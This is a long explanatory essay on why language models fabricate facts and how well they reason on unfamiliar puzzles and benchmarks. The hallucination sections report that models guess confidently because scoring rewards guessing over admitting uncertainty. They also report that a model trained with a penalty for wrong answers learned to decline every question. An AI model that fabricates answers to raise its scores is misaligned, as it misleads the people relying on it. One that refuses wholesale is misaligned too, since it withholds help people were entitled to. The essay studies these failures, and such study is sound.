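share of false statements written ≥ 2 × (share of quiz judged wrongly) − V ÷ E − δ

For example, suppose a body of text mentions 1,000 people equally often, and the part used for training gives the birthdays of 800 of them. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true statements about birthdays and 364,000 false ones. The model gives each of the 800 birthdays it has seen a probability of 1 in 1,000. It spreads the remaining 20 per cent of the probability evenly over every date for the other 200 people, so each of those statements gets 1 in 365,000, just below the cutoff of 1 in 364,000.

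In the quiz, the model accepts the 800 known birthdays and rejects everything else. It wrongly rejects 200 of the 1,000 true statements but makes no mistakes on the false ones, so it misjudges 10 per cent of the quiz. Doubling that gives 20 per cent. V ÷ E is about 0.3 per cent and δ is zero, so at least 19.7 per cent of what the model writes must be false. The actual figure is 19.9 per cent, because a fifth of its statements concern the 200 unknown people and it gets 364 out of 365 of those wrong.

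The model could avoid these errors by never mentioning the 200 people. It would then write only about the other 800, who make up 80 per cent of the real text. The term δ measures this mismatch. It would be 20 per cent here, and the theorem would no longer guarantee any errors. But pretraining discourages this, because a model with such a mismatch could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. When δ is small, Kalai and colleagues call the model calibrated, like a weather forecaster whose average forecast matches how often it rains.

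#### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how much a model doesn't know. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, 20 of them from species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird is from a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20 per cent of new birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the text doesn't give. A calibrated model should fabricate answers to at least about that share of the questions.

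The exact theorem subtracts some corrections:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2 ÷ E_c − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

E_c is the number of possible wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. If δ is zero and 20 per cent of the facts appear once, the minimum error rate is 18 per cent with 100 million examples but about 8 per cent with 1 million. The simple rule is therefore accurate only for very large collections of text.

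The theorem fits the fact that models rarely get capital cities wrong, since the training text repeats them constantly. Collecting more text would repeat some facts that had appeared only once, but it would also add new people who are mentioned only once, so the error rate need not approach zero.

The theory also relies on a narrow definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework of Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is whatever the source of the training documents contains. If that source is Wikipedia, a true sentence missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. The 2025 paper separates true statements from false ones, but it still assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods. Real text contains many, which gives models another source of error.

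### Which of these errors come from the design

Kalai and colleagues say their analysis does not rely on next-word prediction or on the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They note that people also speak one word at a time. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), blames next-word pretraining more, but its proof still covers any model that learns to match the distribution of a text.

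A model's design can cause errors too. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from the previous two. Suppose such a model has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The previous two words are "out of" in both sentences, so the model favours the same answer for both and can't do better than 50 per cent, however much text its developers train it on. Developers removed this error by changing the design so that models read the whole sentence. LeCun says today's models need a change of design too.

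A more recent example is counting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which contains one. The software cuts the word into the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so the network does not receive the word letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells out the word first and reliably counts correctly. The weakness came from the design, but developers overcame it without abandoning next-token prediction, by training the model to write out its reasoning.

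Invented references are harder to explain. Authors publicise their work, so most publications appear several times in the training text, and the theorem about one-off facts gives little reason to expect errors about them. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That supports LeCun's view that the design matters, though the obvious remedy is to give the model a database.

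### Why tests reward guessing

On most tests, a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. So a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for expressing uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below an answer that contains factual errors.

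They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t). A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 3), and one that is 70 per cent sure loses 0.2. At t = 0.9, the penalty rises to 9 points. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, and the 2026 version gives 3.)

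Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns show what their scores would have been with a penalty of 1 or 3 points for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |

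On the usual measure, accuracy, o4-mini scores 4.6 points higher, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 per cent right and o4-mini 20.2. The two models therefore had about the same factual knowledge, and the difference in the table comes from how often each one guessed.

This comparison is strong evidence that training can greatly reduce fabrication without a new architecture. GPT-5-mini would have guessed right on only about one in eleven of the questions it declined. But it was still not cautious enough, since more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

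The experiment is less conclusive about why developers let models guess. It shows that accuracy scores can make a more cautious model look worse, but not that changing the scores would change how developers train their models. Developers can reward caution whatever the leaderboards measure, and GPT-5-mini suggests that OpenAI had already begun to do so.

### What abstaining costs

The proof about pretraining does not apply to a model that abstains whenever it lacks the answer, because such a model is not calibrated to the training text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never fabricates, but it cannot help anyone write an essay. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that accuracy will never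 reach 100 per cent because the answers to some questions cannot be found, but that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain.

To see how much models lose by abstaining, the researchers had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and if they didn't, the software replaced the answer with "I don't know". We can derive the wrong-answer figures in the table from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

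| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | No answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

For three of the models, this check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers. It also removed some right ones, since a model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the other. Most of the remaining errors were ones the model made consistently, which asking twice cannot catch.

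The models generally abstained more when told that the penalty for a wrong answer was higher, but not enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering.

#### Training a model to abstain

A developer can reward abstention directly, but the training easily goes wrong. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that gets 20 per cent of its questions right loses 0.6 points per answer on average, so the easiest way to improve its score is to stop answering. *KARL* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, a model soon declined every question. Earlier methods that avoided this extreme still lost a lot of accuracy. The method proposed in *KARL* keeps a better balance, though its developers used only 19,200 training questions.

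*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows both the benefit and the drawback of declining to answer in finished models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave accurate descriptions for 38.8 per cent of its questions, but Llama fabricated on 30 per cent and Gemma on nearly 59, because Llama declined far more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. They may have withheld many correct answers, though declining was sensible if they would have got nearly all of those questions wrong.

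### A proof that applies to every program

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that no computer program can be a general problem solver without sometimes fabricating. They use a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Imagine a table with a row for every model and a column for every question. The first few entries might look like this:

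| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **9** | 2 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 7 | **1** |
| Right answer | 5 | 10 | 2 |

We define the right answers by adding 1 to each number on the diagonal. Model 1 is therefore wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on. Training doesn't help, because Xu and colleagues give each model a separate row for every stage of its training. In a stronger version of the proof, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

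The proof assumes that each question has exactly one right answer, that a model always gives some output, and that it learns only from examples of questions with their answers. It also allows the right answers to follow any rule a computer could calculate. This last assumption is the weak point, because it lets the mathematician choose right answers that differ from whatever the models say. The proof shows that every model would be wrong in some possible world, but it doesn't show how often a model is wrong in the actual world.

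Xu and colleagues also give examples that don't need an invented world. One is to list every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. The list has more than a billion entries when n is 30 and doubles in length with each extra letter, so no practical model can finish it for large n. But Xu and colleagues count any output that differs from the right one as a hallucination, which puts an unfinished list in the same category as an invented court case.

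The result does not depend on architecture. LeCun's proposed machine would run on a computer, so it would also have a row in the table, as would a program built entirely from Marcus's symbols. The theorem therefore gives no more reason to give up on language models than on JEPA.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that the theorem matters little in practice. A model could answer the first trillion questions in the table correctly and get every later one wrong. It would then fabricate on infinitely many questions, but nobody would notice if people asked only the first trillion.

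Xu and colleagues describe two exceptions to their theorem. A model that declines every question fabricates nothing, but one that answers even some unfamiliar questions will be wrong in some possible world. The theorem also doesn't apply to a model that can consult a database or search engine, because that model gets information about the truth from outside its training examples.

### How often the models of 2026 fabricate

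*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall in fields with commercial or academic value. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, runs it on new models without letting them search. The test's index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. A model's accuracy minus its index is therefore its share of wrong answers.

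In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57 per cent and an index of 20, so it was wrong on 37 per cent of the questions and declined nearly all the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was almost as accurate, at 55 per cent, but its index of 33 means it was wrong on only 22 per cent. Two models with similar knowledge can fabricate at very different rates.

The company calculates its hallucination rate by dividing the number of questions a model answered wrongly by the number it didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. For GPT-5.5, this is 37 out of 43, or 86 per cent. The next table shows each developer's leading models over about a year. Where it gives a maximum accuracy, the model was not among the three most accurate, so it can't have been more accurate than the model in third place.

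| Developer | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: over 84% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 49% | Gemini 4 Carbon: at most 35% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: over 84% | GPT-5.5: 86% | GPT-6 Astra: at most 63% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus: 48% | Claude Opus 4.7: at most 68% | Claude Opus 5.5: at most 53% |

The late 2025 figures come from the article in which Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test. Google's models now guess much less often. OpenAI's improved only with GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's, which guessed least at first, show no clear improvement. These companies all train large language models, so their different trends suggest that fabrication does not follow automatically from the architecture.

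The best models now also answer more questions correctly. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with an index of 54, so it was right on at least 54 per cent of the questions and wrong on at most about 12 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, but its index was 46 because it was wrong on 22 per cent. A lawyer might prefer Gemini because it makes fewer errors, while someone who checks every answer might prefer Claude.

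A low hallucination rate alone means little, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis reports that the lowest rate in September 2026, 1 per cent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined almost every question. Small differences in scores also mean little, since Claude Fable 5.1's index moved from 43 to 46 between two versions of the results.

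These rates probably overstate how often a chatbot with a search engine invents facts, because it can look up many of the answers. Some errors remain, because search can't find a birthday that nobody has published.

### Whether larger models fabricate more as they write

Short questions can't show whether fabrication gets worse over a long answer. Chakrabarti (2026) tested this in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, but his conclusion that "Bigger language models are less reliable" is broader than his results support.

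He had openly released models write long answers to prompts on 401 topics from a collection called LongFact++. A version of Claude with web search then split each answer into separate claims and marked each as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti estimated the share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer, and how much it rose by the end relative to that starting rate. For the Qwen3 models, we can multiply these out to get the rate at the end:

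| Size | Unsupported at start | Relative rise | Unsupported at end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 |

The end rates are approximate because the two published columns come from different statistical fits. Still, the largest model fabricated less than the smallest throughout the answer, and it was more reliable at the end than the smallest was at the start.

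The relative rise exaggerates the problem because it is measured against the starting rate, which is lower in better models. The smallest model started at 63 per cent, so even if every claim at the end had been false, its rate would have risen by only 59 per cent, compared with 152.8 per cent for the largest model. In percentage points, the rate rose most for the 4-billion-parameter model and less for the two largest.

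Chakrabarti also measures how much the log-odds of a claim being unsupported change from the start of an answer to the end. This measure is better because it does not divide by the starting rate. The change was 0.40 for the smallest model and 1.14 for the largest, so larger models do deteriorate more by this measure. But most of the difference between models arose between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

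In his other two tests, the larger model did worse. On biographies, the share of supported claims fell from 67.2 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model to 65.1 per cent for the 32-billion one. On subjects drawn from real chatbot conversations, it fell from 42.3 to 37.1 per cent. Neither drop is large, but they are a reason not to assume that larger models always give more accurate long answers.

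The rise in errors within an answer may also occur because later claims concern more obscure facts. People who write about a scientist tend to begin with her best-known discovery and get to her schooldays later. If models do the same, their later claims would be less accurate even if earlier mistakes had no effect.

#### When one fabrication leads to another

Chakrabarti also checked what happened after each claim. To make the comparison fairer, he used only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

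| Size | Next claim unsupported, after a supported claim | Next claim unsupported, after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

From 1.7 billion parameters upward, the gap stays at about 20 percentage points, and the ratio he emphasises grows because the other errors become rarer. After a fabrication, the 8-billion-parameter model was still much less likely to fabricate again than the smallest one. When he made the models always choose their most probable token, the ratio no longer rose steadily with size, though that test used only 32 prompts.

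The pattern resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in sums, but neighbouring claims also tend to be about the same subject. If a model is accurate about a politician's career but not her family, its false claims about her family will appear close together even if none of them causes the next.

To try to isolate the cause, Chakrabarti compared the model's next-token probabilities after a fabrication with those of a larger model. He made tokens less likely when the disagreement between the two was unusually far from its average, while keeping the average fixed. This cut later unsupported claims by 35 to 74 per cent, and it is his best evidence that what a model does after a mistake matters. But some of the improvement may have come from the larger model's extra knowledge about which words were implausible.

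One of his findings is a problem for abstention, because it suggests that a model that abstains only when it is uncertain may catch the first false claim in an answer and miss the rest. At the first false claim, the model's next-token probabilities became much more spread out, which a program could use as a warning, but most of that extra spread disappeared within about a token. A common detector, which has the model answer several times and checks whether the meanings differ, also gave weaker signals on later false claims, although there were nearly four times as many of them.

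This is a preprint by a single author, and nobody has checked Claude's labels against human judgements. Chakrabarti acknowledges that labelling errors could affect his results. The models had at most 32 billion parameters and could not search. They also ran with thinking switched off, and self-conditioning disappeared in the thinking models that Sinha and colleagues tested. The results are therefore weak evidence about the leading chatbots of 2026.

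### What this means for LeCun's explanation

LeCun is right that larger models alone won't eliminate fabrication. A calibrated model will invent some facts if its training text leaves them out, and making the network bigger can't recover a missing birthday. But this error comes from matching the distribution of incomplete text, and it would occur whether or not the model wrote one token at a time. A lack of common sense is a poor explanation for both invented birthdays and invented court cases.

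Chakrabarti's results give the token-by-token explanation some support in long answers. Qwen3-32B's rate of unsupported claims more than doubled from the start of its answers to the end, and a system that planned and checked its answer before writing might avoid part of that rise. But about 11 per cent of Qwen3-32B's claims were already unsupported at the start, when few errors could have accumulated.

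The comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini is harder to reconcile with LeCun's view. GPT-5-mini is also a language model, yet it gave about a quarter as many wrong answers with roughly the same knowledge. LeCun can reply that the problem remains, because GPT-5-mini was still wrong on a fifth of the questions and declined to answer most of the others. No model on AA-Omniscience combines broad knowledge with a negligible error rate either.

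If people asked LeCun's own machine about facts it had never encountered, it too could decline to answer or guess, depending on how its cost module weighed a wrong answer against no answer.

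## Reasoning on unfamiliar problems

A model can sometimes use reasoning to solve a problem it has never seen, though not to work out an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday. LeCun and Marcus both expect language models to do badly on unfamiliar problems, because training covers only a small part of what people might ask. Since 2023, researchers have tested this with problems that differ from the training data in controlled ways. Newer models pass many of the early tests, but some of the same failures still appear on larger or more unusual problems.

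### Multiplication beyond the training examples

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can combine simple steps into a longer calculation. The tasks were multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the highest sum without picking two neighbours. From the list 3, 5, 4, the right choice is 3 and 4. GPT-4 got only 59 per cent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. On all three tasks, accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

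To test whether the models had seen too few examples, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Adding written working to the training examples didn't change this. Nor did continuing the training long after accuracy had levelled off, which cost $90,000.

The models got some digits right by using shortcuts. The product of 347 and 268 ends in 6 because 7 × 8 does, so a model can get the last digit without doing the rest of the multiplication. Dziri and colleagues concluded that models mostly match parts of a problem to calculations in their training data.

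The limit has since risen. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50 per cent up to eight-digit numbers, but every model failed at 15 digits. Long multiplication takes one small product for each pair of digits, so three-digit numbers need 9 products, eight-digit numbers need 64 and 15-digit numbers need 225. The two tests were not identical, but the newer models can clearly handle much longer calculations. Failing at 225 products doesn't show that a model lacks the general method, since a person working by hand would probably make a mistake too.

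Models reason much less well when they can't write out their steps. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that the best models can then reliably follow chains of only five or six links, of the kind "the key is in the box, the box is in the drawer, the drawer is in the desk." This is consistent with LeCun's point that models do a fixed amount of computation for each token.

### School problems with new details

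GSM8K is a popular set of school mathematics problems, so its questions may have leaked into training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made versions with extra conditions and versions with an irrelevant remark.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
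|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The effect of new names and numbers is the weakest of these findings. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) found it statistically significant in only 8 of 20 models. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained some or all of the decline in several models. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under a different statistical test, but they dispute that test's assumptions.

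The irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Most models did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the remark.

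Later models seem less easily misled, but Gema and colleagues found that irrelevant numbers could still mislead Claude Opus 4 when it reasoned at length.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) made the broader claim that reasoning models suffer a "complete accuracy collapse" once a puzzle passes a certain size.

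Their best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, and the solver has to move it to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The team gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

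The models coped with small stacks but began to fail almost completely at seven or eight disks. Around that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. They did no better even when the prompt included the procedure for solving the puzzle and they only had to carry it out.

#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the experiment. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough to write out the Tower of Hanoi solution for about 12 disks. Models also sometimes stopped early, with a note that this was to avoid making the answer too long.

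Lawsen also found a serious mistake in how Apple's team scored another puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but Apple's team counted the models' failures to solve it as errors.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the stacks of more than 12 disks in a revised version. They pointed out that the models had already failed the puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Output limits didn't explain the failures with eight disks either, because the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255.

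In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on both puzzles. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so the model never had to write a long answer, but it still struggled with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

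On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs. These large puzzles are easier than their size suggests because the boat held four. Two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone over in 197 trips. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

Lawsen was therefore right about the impossible puzzles, but his explanation of the Hanoi failures doesn't hold up well.

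#### Why accuracy can collapse suddenly

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) suggest that a sudden collapse comes from an accumulation of small errors, although it looks as if the model has stopped reasoning. At each step of a long, repetitive task, the network has to pick out a few relevant tokens among many similar ones. They propose that it does this slightly inaccurately, and that the model writes a wrong token once the accumulated error crosses a threshold.

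Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures the noise per token, and the other, q, is roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, the formula reduces to:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

Here c is the length of the task, and the table uses an r of 0.001. For comparison, the last column uses a constant error rate of 1.3 per cent per step, chosen so that the two agree at 30 steps.

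| Length of task | Accuracy if noise adds up | Accuracy at a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 88% |
| 20 | 92% | 77% |
| 30 | 67% | 67% |
| 50 | 33% | 51% |
| 100 | 10% | 26% |

If the noise adds up, accuracy stays near 100 per cent and then drops steeply as tasks get longer, even though the noise per token stays the same. The formula also implies that a model with a quarter of the noise could handle tasks twice as long at the same accuracy.

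Raju and Netrapalli tested this with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. A constant error rate, as in LeCun's formula, did not fit well. A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many shapes, so the result doesn't prove the mechanism is right. But it shows that a sudden collapse doesn't necessarily mean that a model has stopped reasoning.

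The formula is less helpful for an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, where the model has to find a plan rather than repeat a simple step many times. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples of this puzzle with more than two pairs are rare on the web. If so, the failure fits Marcus's view that models do badly on problems far from their training examples.

Newer models can carry out much longer procedures. In the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 completed 2,176 additions, more than twice the number of moves needed to solve a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. But *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models as recent as GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, including Hanoi, still argues that accuracy collapses as the puzzles grow.

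### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet began, give every puzzle a new rule to try to prevent memorisation. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few patterns before and after a change, works out the rule behind the change and applies it to a new pattern. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20 per cent until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

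Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose much faster. The best score was 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and the winner of that year's competition, which restricted computing resources, reached 24 per cent. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

By then, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) had introduced a harder version, a set of simple games with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People could solve every game, but in March 2026 every frontier model scored below 1 per cent.

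The scoring is strict. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human's actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needed 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model gets 25 per cent, and no model can score above 100 per cent. A model that solves every level but uses about 1.8 times as many actions as the human scores only 30 per cent.

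The table includes intermediate scores from Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter article.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, official setup |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent, but that result doesn't belong in this table. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two results come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

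These features affect scores a great deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent when OpenAI turned on similar features, compared with 7.8 per cent in the official test. (OpenAI calls this a tripling in its headline, so it may have used a different baseline.) Comparing 99.9 per cent with the March scores would therefore conflate improvements in the model with improvements in its memory.

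The higher score is still a genuine result. Chollet considers such settings fair if every user has access to them and nobody designed them for the test. On 28 October 2026, the news site EconoTimes still reported the same two figures.

### What a solved test proves

The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in six months is strong evidence against the idea that language models can't work out the rules of a new game. It is weaker evidence that they can handle any unfamiliar problem, because a new game can belong to a familiar genre. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games, though nobody has shown that it did.

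Results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, give some reason to suspect that Opus 5's training covered the usual kinds of game. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. But it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

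*VRIQ* (2026) also suggests that success on one kind of puzzle transfers only partly to others. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 53.1 per cent on its abstract visual puzzles, about twice the average of 17 other models but far below Opus 5's 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Some of the models' errors may come from misreading the pictures rather than bad reasoning.

Leaked answers can also make models look better than they are. Shojaee and colleagues found that models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 AIME, although people did better on the 2025 one. A likely reason is that the 2024 problems had been online longer and had entered the training data.

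Flawed questions can instead make language models look less capable than they are. Even a perfect reasoner would have scored zero on Apple's impossible river-crossing puzzles, and anyone who didn't check the puzzles might have mistaken that score for a permanent limit of language models.

Unsolved mathematical problems have no leaked answers or standard solutions for a model to reuse. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. If the proof is right, the model didn't copy it from its training data. But one success, which the company chose to publicise, doesn't show how often the model fails, and the same model scored 7.8 per cent on simple games.

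### What running code can fix

Oliver's kiwis show which errors a tool removes. Suppose a model reads the problem correctly but adds badly, and writes 44 + 58 + 88 = 180. If it writes a line of code instead, the computer will add correctly:

print(44 + 58 + 2 * 44) → 190

Now suppose the model wrongly takes off the five small kiwis:

print(44 + 58 + 2 * 44 - 5) → 185

The computer has again done the arithmetic correctly, but the answer is still wrong. Running the program a hundred times would give 185 every time. A proof checker wouldn't help either, because it could confirm that 44 + 58 + 88 − 5 = 185 but not that this is the right calculation for Oliver's problem.

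Tools are most useful when a model understands the task but can't carry it out reliably, as in the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, although he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for this puzzle are probably in the training data, and that a student who uses software in a calculus exam hasn't shown that she understands calculus. Their objection is fair if the purpose is to test the network alone, but the program does remove the error for someone who wants the puzzle solved.

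Something similar works for logic. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025), small models used Z3, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements. They were more accurate than a DeepSeek model that reasoned in words, and they needed about a fifth as much computation. The small models still had to translate each problem into logic correctly.

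### Whether tools support Marcus

These results support Marcus, who was right that symbols would help with long, exact calculations. Code interpreters and logic solvers work with explicit variables and rules, so they can handle cases of any size, such as 15-digit multiplication, where networks alone still fail.

Those who favour scaling can reply that the network learned to use these tools, so nobody has to write separate rules for when to multiply or which logical statements to pass to Z3. The best models also invent notation. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra described the rules of unfamiliar games in a symbolic shorthand, which it used to keep track of the game and plan its moves. A trained network thus produced something that looks a lot like the symbolic reasoning Marcus asked for.

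Hand-built structure has done less well on new problems. With a harness made for one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The evidence therefore supports Marcus on the value of symbols, but his opponents on how a general system should come to use them.

### Problems that no program can check

Nearly all the progress described in this section comes from tasks that give the model a way to test its ideas. ARC-AGI-2 supplies worked examples, so a system can check a proposed rule against them before it answers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* says the best systems in the 2025 competition repeatedly proposed, checked and revised their solutions. In ARC-AGI-3, the game responds to every move, so a system can test its ideas as it plays.

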